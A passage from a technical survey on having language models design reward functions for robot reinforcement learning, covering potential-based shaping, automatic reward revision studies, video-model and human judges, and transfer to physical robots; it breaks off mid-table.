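where T is the maximum number of steps. In the key example this gives 10 × 100 × 1 = 1,000, far more than the 20 for holding the key. The formula assumes that the bonuses are at least as large at the moment of success as they were earlier. A finishing bonus of one fixed size is less reliable, because generated rewards vary widely in scale. In *Text2Touch*, no generated reward led to success until the language model could scale the success bonus and the failure penalty itself.

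Removing bonuses can cause other failures. *FlowDPG* (2026) tested this on a physical robot that had to open a small case, handle its pods, close the case and put it down. Without a bonus for completing each stage, finishing a stage earned barely more reward than hovering near its end. With only a final bonus, the policy often put the case straight down without opening it, which left the case looking much as it would after the full task.

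### Misread variables, weak terms and terms that cancel

In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write whole training environments, including the reward and the rules for ending an attempt. On three tasks (a running ant, a walking humanoid and an arm lifting an object), Claude Code's code ran in 27 of 30 trials, but none produced a successful policy.

Some failed ant environments, written by another agent, mixed up two ways of measuring velocity. The policy's inputs gave velocity relative to the ant's own body, while the reward needed velocity along a fixed direction in the world, and nothing specified the conversion. If the reward uses body-relative velocity, an ant that has turned 90 degrees earns full reward for running the wrong way. The speed term then rises without the ant covering more distance in the right direction. A quick test is to turn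 the robot sideways in the simulator, move it at 1 m/s and print the velocity variable.

Better documentation in the prompt prevents many of these errors. In the grid-world study, language models confused the numbers that stand for actions, such as 0 for turning left. When the prompt listed every action and every available field, the checks found no invalid actions or undocumented fields in any initial or final reward function.

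Whether a term is too weak depends on the size of the other terms. Turcato and colleagues used the reward b − d to train a simulated point to reach a target, where d is the distance to the target and b is a constant bonus. If d ranges from 0 to 1, the reward ranges from 9 to 10 when b = 10, and from 0 to 1 when b = 1. The reward is highest at the target in both cases, but the policy learned much less well with b = 10 because nearly all positions earned similar rewards. The average reward is high in such cases even if the policy learns poorly, so the logs should also show how much the reward varies.

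Terms can also cancel, as in the earlier walking reward whose effort penalty wiped out the reward for speed. Je-Gal and colleagues print a subtler example for a humanoid. Leaving out its penalties, the reward per step is

3.5 × tanh(v) × U × H + 1.0 × U + 0.8 × H + 0.5 × Z

Here v is forward speed, and U, H and Z score uprightness, heading and height. If each score has a maximum of 1, a humanoid that stands perfectly still earns 2.3. If it moves at 0.5 m/s but leans and veers enough to halve U and H, it earns 1.8, with 0.4 for speed and 1.4 for posture. Walking upright at 1 m/s would earn about 5.0, but the first clumsy steps earn less than standing still. The penalties, which include 8 points for ending early, make those steps even less rewarding.

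The humanoid reward that worked for Je-Gal and colleagues had a separate term for forward speed, so the robot received some reward even for a crooked step. They identified the faults by reading the failed code, without correcting one fault at a time and retraining, so their explanations are plausible but untested.

The rules for ending an attempt can clash with the reward too. One humanoid environment ended the attempt as soon as any part of the robot other than a foot touched something with more than 10 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 1 kg. A policy can hardly learn to recover from a stumble under that rule.

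### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping, the family of dense terms that leaves the best policy unchanged, starts with a function Φ (phi), called the potential, that estimates how promising each state is. At every step, the robot receives an extra reward

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

(This F is the usual symbol for the extra reward and is unrelated to the task score.) Over three steps, the extra rewards add up, with discounting, to

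(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Φ₁ and Φ₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The sum telescopes, leaving only γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀ after T steps. If the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, the total is −Φ₀, which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

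Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved that, without assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy.

In the key example, let Φ be 1 while the robot holds the key and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Picking up the key adds 0.99 to the reward, so the robot still gets an early reward. Each further step with the key subtracts 0.01, and dropping it subtracts 1. Picking it up and dropping it on the next step gives a discounted total of 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0, so the robot gains nothing by repeating the two actions.

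*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the potential must be zero in every final state, a detail that is easy to get wrong. If time runs out after 100 steps and the code still counts the key in the potential, the robot keeps a discounted shaping reward of 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37, about as much as the discounted reward for opening the door on the last step.

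The other detail is the discount factor. If a designer rewards the undiscounted change in progress, Φ(next state) − Φ(state), the result equals the correct formula plus (1 − γ)Φ(next state). In this example, the extra term is 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, which brings back the repeated bonus at the same rate as in the generated function above. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robo-Dopamine* that naive progress rewards of this kind can make a robot favour high-scoring intermediate states over finishing the task.

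Language models rarely write rewards in this form. Typical prompts ask for a sum of terms that score the current state, and Eureka's first prompt doesn't give the discount factor. Penalties for effort don't fit the formula because they depend on the action as well as the state. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* doesn't claim that its generated rewards preserve the best policy.

A program could instead convert the reward terms to potential-based form. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) notes that any term that depends only on the state can serve as a potential. Terms that also depend on the action are harder to convert, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) cites work showing that one general conversion method can change which policy is best.

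*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's progress score as the potential. In a three-state test, the best policy stayed the same with potentials up to 20 times the size of the reward. But the full system works through a list of subgoals, and its formula uses the old subgoal for both potentials in a step. When the subgoal changes, the next step starts from a different potential, so the potentials no longer cancel when summed. The difference stays in the robot's total reward, so the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy doesn't cover those steps.

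Even a correct potential may not help much. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. A poor potential therefore gives the robot bad starting estimates, which it can unlearn, though that may take a long time. The guarantee also covers only the added reward, so any loophole in the original reward remains in the shaped one.

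### Automatic diagnosis and revision

*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, first released in May 2026 and since revised, tested whether automatic diagnoses help a language model repair its rewards. It used nine grid-world puzzles and four simulated-robot tasks, two of them reaching tasks and two locomotion tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote each reward function. On the puzzles, the procedure was:

1. Train a policy for 500 attempts, a short probe run.
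2. Stop revising if it succeeds at least 95% of the time.
3. Otherwise, diagnose the failure. A mean reward above 0.5 with success below 20% triggers a warning about reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, the warning is that the reward is too weak.
4. Give the model its code, the results and the warning, and ask for a revision.
5. After at most three revisions, train a new policy for 3,000 attempts.

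(A third rule looked for stalled learning, but it needed more than 1,000 attempts and so never applied to these probe runs.)

In one run on DoorKey-8×8, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the first reward function gave the agent a reward of 0.01 per step for holding the key. Success in the probe was 29%. The language model then removed that bonus and rewarded new progress across the grid, which raised success to 67%. Larger one-time bonuses raised it to 78%, and the policy trained on the final version reached 99%.

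Over ten seeds, average success on DoorKey-8×8 rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% with revised rewards. On KeyCorridor, a related puzzle, it rose from 31.2% with the model's first attempt to 86.7% after revision. But on a puzzle with lava to avoid, agents did better without shaping (64.4%) than with revised rewards (54.4%).

### What the controls found

The study then varied the information given to the model when it revised a reward. One version included only the numbers from the probe run. Another added the same list of common mistakes for every candidate, but no diagnosis.

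| Method | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, no revision | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revision with numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision with numbers and fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision with numbers, list and diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Best of three first attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |

The fixed list recovered much of the gain. The further improvement from the diagnoses could be due to chance, and so could the lead over picking the best of three first attempts.

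In the original comparison, the first attempts had a weaker prompt than the revisions. A stricter test gave both the full description of the puzzle and the list of mistakes. It covered three language models, with ten seeds for each model and task:

| Model | DoorKey-8×8, first → revised | KeyCorridor, first → revised |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% → 94.6% | 52.1% → 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | 91.1% → 99.9% | 84.2% → 99.9% |
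| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% → 99.6% | 62.7% → 77.9% |

With six independent comparisons, there is about a 26% chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance test by luck. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for this. Five of the six averages rose, so revision may well help, but ten seeds are too few to confirm it. Haiku's first attempts scored about 21 points higher on both tasks than they had with the short prompt, without extra training.

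Another control used the same number of model calls and training attempts as the diagnostic method. The model wrote two candidate reward functions, then two revisions based on the scores alone, and the best of the four went on to full training. This control reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the diagnostic method. The differences could again be luck, but they are no reason to prefer diagnosis.

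The 86.7% on KeyCorridor is probably too high as well. Four reruns of the standard method, with three to five seeds each, averaged 71%, 55%, 53% and 40%. The matching DoorKey-8×8 reruns were all above 90%. In one small test on KeyCorridor, switching off the reward-hacking warning raised success from 71% to 100%, perhaps because the warning led the model to change rewards that were already working.

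A reasonable approach is to put the list of mistakes in the first prompt, generate a few candidates, and revise only if none works.

### Revising the reward or retraining the policy

Results vary with the reward function that the language model happens to write as well as with the training seed. If J is the final performance, its variance splits into two parts:

Var(J) = variance between functions' average scores + average variance within a function

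To estimate the parts, the study trained five generated functions on the same five seeds, giving 25 runs per task:

| Task | Reward function | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The remainder includes other noise and cases where a reward function works for some seeds but not others. These estimates are rough, and the reward function's share could be from 66% to 100% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 0% to 90% on KeyCorridor.

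The DoorKey-8×8 result is still clear enough to act on. In a separate test, training with one reward function on ten seeds gave success rates with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, while training with ten functions on one seed gave a standard deviation of 47.5 points. Retraining with a bad function on this task therefore wastes time, and the function has to be replaced.

Hopper needed more training instead. With its standard reward, 600 extra attempts raised the average return from 453 to 882. Spending the same total number of attempts on probes, revisions and a final run gave 525.

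A failed candidate reward is worth retraining on two or three new seeds before asking for a revision. If every run fails in the same way, the reward is probably the problem. If some runs succeed, the reward is good enough to learn from, and training longer or choosing settings that make learning more stable is a better use of time.

### Why the diagnoses misfired on locomotion

The two locomotion tasks, Hopper and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, have no yes-or-no test of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero for every policy. Typical rewards were around 2,000, far above the 0.5 threshold, so the reward-hacking warning appeared in every round. The language model responded by removing terms that had been working. On HalfCheetah, the revised rewards averaged a return of 2,040, compared with 2,190 for first attempts.

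The study replaced the rule with one that flags a problem if the average return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5% between the first and second halves of the probe run. This stopped the false alarms but brought no clear gain. The result was 2,215 on HalfCheetah, compared with 2,190 for first attempts, and 472 on Hopper, compared with 485.

The new rule can also fail, because it uses only return, and a policy that exploits a loophole can have a steadily rising return. A task score in physical units, such as the difference between commanded and actual speed, would be a better basis for a warning. The threshold could be the score of a robot that stands still. A policy with a high reward would then be suspect if it scored no better than that.

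## Judging behaviour from video and human feedback

A warning based on the task score only helps if the score measures what the designer wants, and for some behaviours nobody has written such a score. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* that people often care about how an agent does a task as well as whether it finishes. For qualities such as a natural gait or a gentle push, researchers have therefore asked people, and more recently vision-language models (VLMs), to judge the behaviour. VLMs take images or video together with text and answer in text.

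### Revising a reward from written comments

Ma and colleagues tried human feedback with Eureka's running humanoid. In each round, GPT-4 wrote one reward function, a policy was trained with it, and a person commented on the result in a sentence or two of everyday language. The comment replaced the reward reflection in the next prompt.

| Round | Main change to the reward | Problem the person noticed |
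|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays for forward speed, with penalties for effort and falling | The humanoid squat-jumps forward |
| 2 | Adds terms for alternating legs, an upright torso and not jumping | It waddles like a duck, with its torso very low |
| 3 | Pays more for an upright torso and penalises a low one | It hops on one foot |
| 4 | Penalises uneven use of the legs and fast turning | GPT-4 has dropped the low-torso penalty |
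| 5 | Restores the low-torso penalty | |

Twenty students who had not worked on the project then compared two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained from comments and one of the humanoid trained with the best reward from the original Eureka search. A large majority preferred the one trained from comments, although it ran a little slower. Producing that policy took five training runs, compared with up to 400 for the original. All 20 students judged the same two policies, so the vote doesn't show how often written comments would help on other tasks.

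The printed code also contains mistakes that someone watching the robot can miss. The term meant to penalise having both feet off the ground uses joint forces instead of foot contacts, and it sums the count over every robot in the simulator, like the missing `dim=1` in the earlier walking example. The term for alternating legs rewards any gap between two joint positions, so a robot could receive the reward by holding a fixed pose. The comments improved the humanoid's gait but didn't reveal the mistakes in either term.

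A person would need far longer to judge all 80 policies from a normal Eureka search this way. Ma and colleagues suggested that a VLM could watch the videos and write the comments instead.

### Comparing racing drivers in pairs

In November 2025, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues published a system that leaves most of the watching to a VLM. It trains drivers for Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game, to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The search has no task score. Each of its four rounds works as follows:

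1. GPT-4o writes ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of several terms.
2. A filter compares them with preferences from earlier rounds and keeps five.
3. Each of the five trains a driver for 300 epochs, a fifth of the usual training.
4. A VLM, GPT-4.1, compares every pair of drivers, which makes ten comparisons.
5. A statistical model turns the ten results into a ranking.
6. A person watches the top driver and writes a comment, which goes into the next prompt with that driver's reward code and training record.

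A race video is too long for the VLM to process at once, so the program takes the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter, and cuts it into 15-second clips. The VLM receives matching clips of two drivers, along with game data such as their positions and speeds, and describes how the drivers differ. A language model then reads all the descriptions and must choose one driver as the winner. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues found it important to show the clips side by side, because a description can contain mistakes and still identify the better driver.

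The ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each driver a strength b and assumes that

P(driver i beats driver j) = exp(bᵢ) / (exp(bᵢ) + exp(bⱼ))

A driver with a strength of 1 should beat a driver with a strength of 0 about 73% of the time. The program finds the strengths that best fit the results. Here every driver meets every other exactly once, so ranking drivers by strength gives the same order as counting their wins. The model would be more useful if the VLM compared only some of the pairs, or compared some of them several times.

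Even with shortened training, this search takes a lot of computing time. Training for the full 1,500 epochs takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so each shortened run takes roughly two days. A search includes 20 shortened runs, and then the final driver trains for the full time.

### Screening rewards with stored preferences

The filter in the second step uses the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how often a reward function agrees with the VLM's earlier choices. The program saves every pair of recorded drives along with the VLM's preference. For a new reward function, it calculates the average reward per step on both drives and checks whether the preferred drive earns more. If the two agree on P of N pairs, the coefficient is

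σ = (2P − N) / N

With ten stored pairs and eight agreements, σ = (2 × 8 − 10) / 10 = 0.6. Agreement on every pair gives 1, disagreement on every pair gives −1, and random rewards average 0.

CARD's test also replays old recordings under new reward code, but it requires a record of which attempts succeeded. The alignment coefficient needs only preferences, so it works without a definition of success. Like CARD's test, it compares average reward per step instead of the total that training maximises. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues chose the average because the recordings vary in length and a race is very long.

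A score of 0.6 on ten pairs is weak evidence that a reward is good. A worthless reward function that agreed with each preference by coin flip would match at least eight of the ten, and so score at least 0.6, about 5.5% of the time. Among ten such functions, the chance that at least one scored this well would be 43%. Both chances are probably higher in practice, because the ten pairs involve only five drivers and so are not independent.

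Ma, Subramanian and colleagues tested how many preferences the filter needs. They pooled 400 preferences from their runs, calculated the coefficient from samples of different sizes, and checked whether the reward with the higher coefficient had produced the preferred driver. The coefficient was clearly better than guessing only when calculated from about 100 preferences. Each search collected ten per round, so the filter had none to use in the first round and only 30 by the fourth. The researchers conclude that the filter probably contributed little to their results. The test may also slightly overstate the filter's accuracy, because the preferences used to calculate the coefficient were among those it had to predict.

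### Results against GT Sophy

Experts had refined the reward function of GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent, over a long period. To compare the new drivers with GT Sophy, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues ran four-lap races in which the tested driver started last behind 19 cars controlled by the game. They measured time in contact with other cars and time off the track. A driver that exceeded the worst of five GT Sophy agents on either measure counted as finishing last.

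They ran the full system ten times, along with two simpler versions. One trained a single reward per round but kept the human comments, and the other replaced those comments with a language model's summary of the driving.

| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final driver within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Better average place than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
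| Best driver's average distance from first place | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy averaged 318 metres from first place, and a human expert with over 25 years of experience in the series averaged 549. Three of the system's ten runs beat a carefully designed reward.

The human comments made the clearest difference. A gap as large as 10 of 10 against 3 of 10 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The gaps between the full system and the version with one reward per round are small enough to be due to chance, so the benefit of comparing several drivers is less certain. One of the researchers wrote all the comments, and someone who knew less about racing or reward design might not have helped as much.

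Ma, Subramanian and colleagues also checked the VLM against people. Ten people who knew the game compared pairs of drivers without knowing which rewards had produced them, and at least two people judged each pair:

| Who judged | Agreement with the human judges |
|---|---|
| Other people | 78.5% |
| VLM with video and game data | 74.1% |
| VLM with game data only | 71.5% |
| VLM with video only | 63.0% |

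Guessing would give 50%. The VLM came close to human agreement only when it had the game data, and adding video to that data raised its score by less than three points. The people needed only the video. A designer who uses a VLM as a judge should therefore give it positions, speeds and contacts from the simulator as well as video.

The same system trained drivers to race in reverse and to drift as much as possible, two styles that researchers had not tried with reinforcement learning in this game. Human evaluators judged that a single run was enough for each style, but there was no established driver to compare them with.

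### Scoring a task in parts

A preference between two videos identifies the better policy but doesn't locate the fault in either. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called RDA that has a VLM score each part of a task separately. GPT-5 does all the writing and judging during the search:

1. It splits the instruction into about five to ten subtasks.
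2. It writes four or eight candidate rewards, with terms for the subtasks.
3. After training, it looks at images from three attempts by each policy and gives every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, with a written explanation.
4. The program averages the scores and keeps the candidate with the highest average.
5. GPT-5 summarises the recurring failures, rewrites up to one subtask to make it clearer, and revises the reward code.

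The search repeats training, scoring and revision for five rounds. After the first round, policies can start from the previous round's best policy instead of from scratch.

In one task, a humanoid has to walk behind a package, keep both hands on it and push it to a target. The package is an 80 cm cube, but the simulator's code gives it a mass of only about 2.6 kg, so it is easy to throw. The success condition checks only whether the package is within 10 cm of the target horizontally. A package flying over the target when the condition is checked therefore counts as delivered, and the attempt ends there. Eureka's policy threw the package, and throws and careful pushes count equally toward the success rate.

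One of RDA's early policies leaned its torso on the package instead. GPT-5 gave the hand-placement subtask 0.5 and noted that hand contact was weak. It rewrote the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands, then multiplied the reward for forward motion by

min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right hand 0.1, the average is 0.5 but the minimum is 0.1. Multiplying a forward-motion reward of 0.6 by the minimum reduces it to 0.06, so the robot gets little reward unless it uses both hands. The policy reached 100% success early in the search, when its alignment score, which measures how well it followed the instruction, was 0.30. By the end, alignment had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

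RDA's explanations also helped with a more conventional failure. In the PlugCharger task, a robot arm held a charger in front of a socket without pushing it in. The reward almost levelled off about a centimetre from the goal, so the last push added very little to it. GPT-5 identified the plateau and added a term that rises steeply over the final centimetre.

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four tasks for a humanoid, using three random seeds per task. Eureka used the same language model, instructions and training budget as RDA.

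| Tasks | Method | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 12 tabletop | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 12 tabletop | Benchmark's dense reward | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 4 humanoid | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid | Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly above RDA |
| 4 humanoid | Benchmark's dense reward | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Numerical feedback was nearly enough on the tabletop tasks, where there are fewer ways to reach the goal badly. The exception was PlugCharger, which only RDA solved. On the humanoid tasks, RDA improved alignment but not success.

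Most of the improvement came from analysing the attempts. Averaged across PlugCharger and the package task, Eureka scored 0.31 for alignment and 0.50 for success. Starting from the previous round's best policy raised these to 0.35 and 0.55, and adding the analysis of attempts raised them to 0.82 and 0.83. Dividing the task into parts then raised success to 1.0 but barely changed alignment.

A second VLM, GPT-4.1, produced the alignment scores by rating five videos of each policy four times on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper describes dividing the ratings by 5, which would give a minimum score of 0.2, yet it reports 0.08 for the benchmark's reward on the package task. Subtracting 1 from the ratings and then dividing by 4 would explain that figure. If the scores were calculated this way, RDA's 0.70 on the humanoid tasks corresponds to an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, and Eureka's 0.47 to 2.9.

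RDA is also slow on humanoids, taking 240 to 360 GPU hours per task, compared with 20 to 40 for the tabletop tasks. It had trouble when the reward for an early subtask discouraged a later one. In a basketball task, for example, the reward for catching the ball kept the humanoid from exploring how to throw it.

### Judging a tree of experiments

RDA revises the best reward from the latest round, so it can lose a useful idea from an earlier policy that scored badly overall. ROOT, which Sadikoglu and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps every experiment in a tree. Each entry holds a reward function, the trained policy, its measurements, a description of its behaviour on video, and a note on what the experiment suggested.

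After a few initial candidates, a language model chooses each new experiment by playing three roles. A Proposer suggests a change based on the tree of earlier experiments. A Critic looks for flaws in the suggestion and for promising experiments that the Proposer missed. A Strategist then decides which earlier reward to revise and how. The language model writes the new reward, a policy trains from scratch, and a VLM examines video from several angles. The result joins the tree even if it is worse than its parent.

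*RF-Agent* also searches a tree, but it picks the next reward with a formula that depends on the task score, whereas in ROOT the language model reads the records and chooses. The model also picks the final policy from the written descriptions, so it can choose a policy that moves well even if it isn't the fastest. The Proposer is instructed to trust the simulator's measurements when they conflict with the video description. For example, a robot that falls after a few steps has failed even if the description is favourable.

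Sadikoglu and colleagues tested ROOT on seven simulated locomotion tasks and compared it with five other methods. One of these, LAPP, learns a reward from a language model's preferences and normally adds a hand-written reward, which they left out. They measured gaits from simulator data, mainly foot contacts, and judged the two running tasks by speed and survival. Three VLMs not used in the search also rated posture and leg coordination from 1 to 5.

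The table compares ROOT with whichever other method had the best measured result:

| Task | ROOT, measured | Best other method, measured | ROOT, VLM rating | Other method, VLM rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, trot | 86.8% | 79.6% (Eureka) | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Four-legged robot, pace | 78.4% | 77.5% (Text2Reward) | 4.50 | 4.39 |
| Four-legged robot, canter | 70.5% | 70.8% (LAPP) | 3.61 | 3.22 |
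| Ant, sideways crab-crawl | 47.7% | 65.2% (Text2Reward) | 4.44 | 2.72 |
| Ant, spider-creep | 35.5% | 54.4% (LAPP) | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Hopper, hopping fast | 1.82 | 1.71 (CARD) | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| HalfCheetah, running fast | 6.99 | 7.08 (Text2Reward) | 4.33 | 4.11 |

ROOT came first or second on every measured task, while the best alternative differed from task to task. This consistency is more impressive than any single result. The measurements come from one selected policy per method, tested on three seeds, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the search were repeated.

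On the crab-crawl, spider-creep and canter, the average measured score fell from 51.2% to 10.7% when the language model had no access to past experiments. Removing the video feedback as well reduced it to 1.9%. Sadikoglu and colleagues did not test a version that kept the past experiments and removed only the video, so the contribution of video to the complete system is unknown.

### When video judges and measurements disagree

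When the VLMs and the contact measure disagree, as they did on the crab-crawl, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. The VLMs scored ROOT's policy well above Text2Reward's, by 4.44 to 2.72, but Text2Reward did better on the contact measure, by 65.2% to 47.7%. The instruction was for the ant to crawl sideways like a crab, with coordinated legs and a low, stable body. The contact measure checked whether legs on the same side moved together, which was not in the instruction, and it did not measure body height. The VLMs' scores may therefore have matched the request better than the contact measure did. Text2Reward's contact score also varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points.

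Human votes gave the VLMs some support. Sadikoglu and colleagues showed raters pairs of videos for the crab-crawl, spider-creep and canter, without naming the methods. Excluding ties, ROOT won between 51% and 63% of the votes, depending on the task, and 51% is hardly different from an even split. These figures also pool all the competing methods, including some that had almost completely failed, such as Eureka on the crab-crawl, with a measured score of 1.8%. We therefore can't tell from them whether people preferred ROOT to the strongest alternative on each task.

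The VLMs' ratings of the trot are harder to defend, because the instruction specified which legs should move together. They gave Language to Rewards 4.61 out of 5 for a policy that measured 9.8%, and LAPP 3.94 for one that measured 0%. Language to Rewards is also the "strongest baseline" in the paper's headline comparison, where its average VLM rating is 3.56 and ROOT's is 4.14.

Even these low scores could result from the wrong speed rather than the wrong leg order. The trot score multiplies its four parts, so a robot with perfect survival and 0.9 for both foot contacts and smoothness would score only 9.7% if its speed tracking were 0.12. The instruction specified a steady speed, but the robot was scored against a target of 0.5 m/s. Reporting the four parts separately would show whether the VLMs had missed a bad gait or the formula had penalised a good trot at the wrong speed.

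### A trot on a physical robot

Sadikoglu and colleagues also ran ROOT's trot on a physical Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, without further training. During training in simulation, they had varied friction and body mass and delayed the motor commands. They compared the policy with Unitree's controller, which plans movements using a model of the robot, and with a policy trained on a hand-written reward. Each controller had seven or eight trials.

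The foot sensors showed that diagonal legs still landed together and the two pairs alternated. ROOT's policy had the most regular stepping rhythm and the most consistent timing between diagonal legs. It also moved the joints less abruptly than Unitree's controller. But with Unitree's controller, the diagonal feet landed closer together in time, which is part of the definition of a trot.

These measurements come from the robot's sensors, so they don't depend on a VLM's evaluation. The test covered only straight-line walking at up to 0.6 m/s and didn't include the other language-model methods. It therefore shows that one trot transferred to hardware, but not that judging video during the search improved the transfer. DrEureka addresses transfer to hardware more directly.

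### Errors that two judges share

If one VLM guides a search and another grades the result, the grader may miss the same faults as the guide. Suppose a search produces 100 policies, of which ten are good. The guide accepts nine of the good ones and nine of the 90 bad ones. If the grader makes mistakes at the same rate but independently, it will accept about eight of the nine good policies and one of the nine bad ones, which exposes the problem. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it will accept all 18, and the search will appear 100% accurate even though half of its chosen policies are bad.

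Real judges probably fall somewhere between these extremes. The systems differ in how well they guard against the problem:

| System | Judge during the search | Final judge | Check that doesn't use a VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka with comments | One person | 20 people | The people themselves |
| Gran Turismo | GPT-4.1 and one person | Race results | Time off track and in contact, plus ten human judges |
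| RDA | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 and the success condition | Success condition only |
| ROOT | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Three other VLMs and simulator measurements | Foot contacts, speed, human votes and robot sensors |

RDA has the weakest protection. Its success condition can't distinguish a push from a throw, and no people rated how well the policies followed the instructions. The evidence for better alignment on the humanoid tasks therefore depends on GPT-4.1's judgments. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5 to reduce bias, but both models come from OpenAI and may make similar errors.

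RDA's search also lacks an independent verifier, because GPT-5 both writes the rewards and judges the policies. It is prompted to support its scores with the values of the reward terms, which it wrote itself. In the package example, it cited a low value for hand contact as evidence. If that term had measured the position of the hands incorrectly, the same error could have affected both the training and the judgement. Contact forces taken directly from the simulator would be a better check.

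ROOT uses models from different companies to write rewards and to analyse videos, and it has the widest range of outside checks. Sadikoglu and colleagues found through these checks that VLM ratings alone could not establish that a gait was correct.

A designer can test a video judge before starting a search by having people compare about 100 pairs of policies and measuring how often the judge agrees with them. If it agrees about 74% of the time, the standard error would be about 4.4 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from a judge that agrees 63% of the time, but not from another person who agrees 78.5% of the time. The pairs should include policies that cheat in known ways, such as throwing the package or hopping backwards. Robot reward models trained specifically to score robot videos need the same test.

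## Testing the result on a physical robot

A policy can pass every check described so far in simulation and fall over on its first step on a real floor. Sadikoglu and colleagues transferred one trot to a Unitree Go2, but many gaits trained on generated rewards have been tested only in simulation. Atasever and colleagues list this lack of physical testing as a limitation of their work.

### Why simulated success may not transfer

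On a physical robot, the reward design problem becomes

(R*, 𝒯*) = arg max F_real(A(R, 𝒯))

Here 𝒯 is the set of physical conditions that the simulator draws from during training, such as different levels of floor friction. F_real is the task score on the physical robot. Running every candidate on the robot would be slow and dangerous, so the search uses the simulated score. The search therefore favours policies that benefit from the simulator's errors as well as policies that are good.

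Some of the mistakes concern friction. A foot slips if it pushes sideways with more force than the friction coefficient times the load on it. If the simulator uses a coefficient of 1.0, a foot carrying 60 newtons can push sideways with up to 60 newtons. On a smooth real floor with a coefficient of 0.4, the same foot slips above 24 newtons.

Menlo's *reinforcement learning reward design*, a set of engineering notes on a walking humanoid, reports that changing the reward was not enough to make the policy transfer to the physical robot. The policy worked on hardware only after engineers had also made the motor model, timing and sensor inputs more like those of the real robot.

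Simulated motors also don't overheat and simulated gears don't break, so violent motion has no downside in simulation unless the reward penalises it. Simulators can produce false readings too. In one cube-turning task, simulation errors produced extreme readings of the cube's rotation speed, so the researchers asked for only a slow rotation.

### How DrEureka prepares a policy for hardware

The cube task comes from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, the main early demonstration that a language model can help with transfer as well as with the reward. The system relies on domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's physics during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. It works in four steps:

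1. GPT-4 writes and revises rewards as in Eureka, but the prompt includes safety instructions.
2. A program runs the best policy in simulations with altered physics. It changes one parameter at a time and records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.
3. GPT-4 receives these workable ranges and decides which parameters to randomise, and by how much. It does this 16 times independently.
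4. A new policy trains with each of the 16 settings and the same reward, and all of them go to the robot.

The first robot was a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged machine. The prompt asked it to run at exactly 2 m/s. The safety instructions added that the torso should stay level and about 0.34 m high, that the legs should move smoothly and avoid their joint limits, and that commands should change little from step to step. GPT-4's final reward multiplied five scores:

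R = exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5|h − 0.34|) × exp(−5 × tilt) × L × exp(−0.1 × change in command)

Here v is forward speed, h is torso height, and L is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. A robot that runs at full speed with its torso 20 cm too low keeps exp(−1), or 37%, of the reward.

Without the safety instructions, GPT-4 wrote a reward with terms for speed, body rotation and smooth commands, but none for torso height. Ma and colleagues trained policies on both rewards without domain randomisation:

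| Prompt | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot |
|---|---|---|
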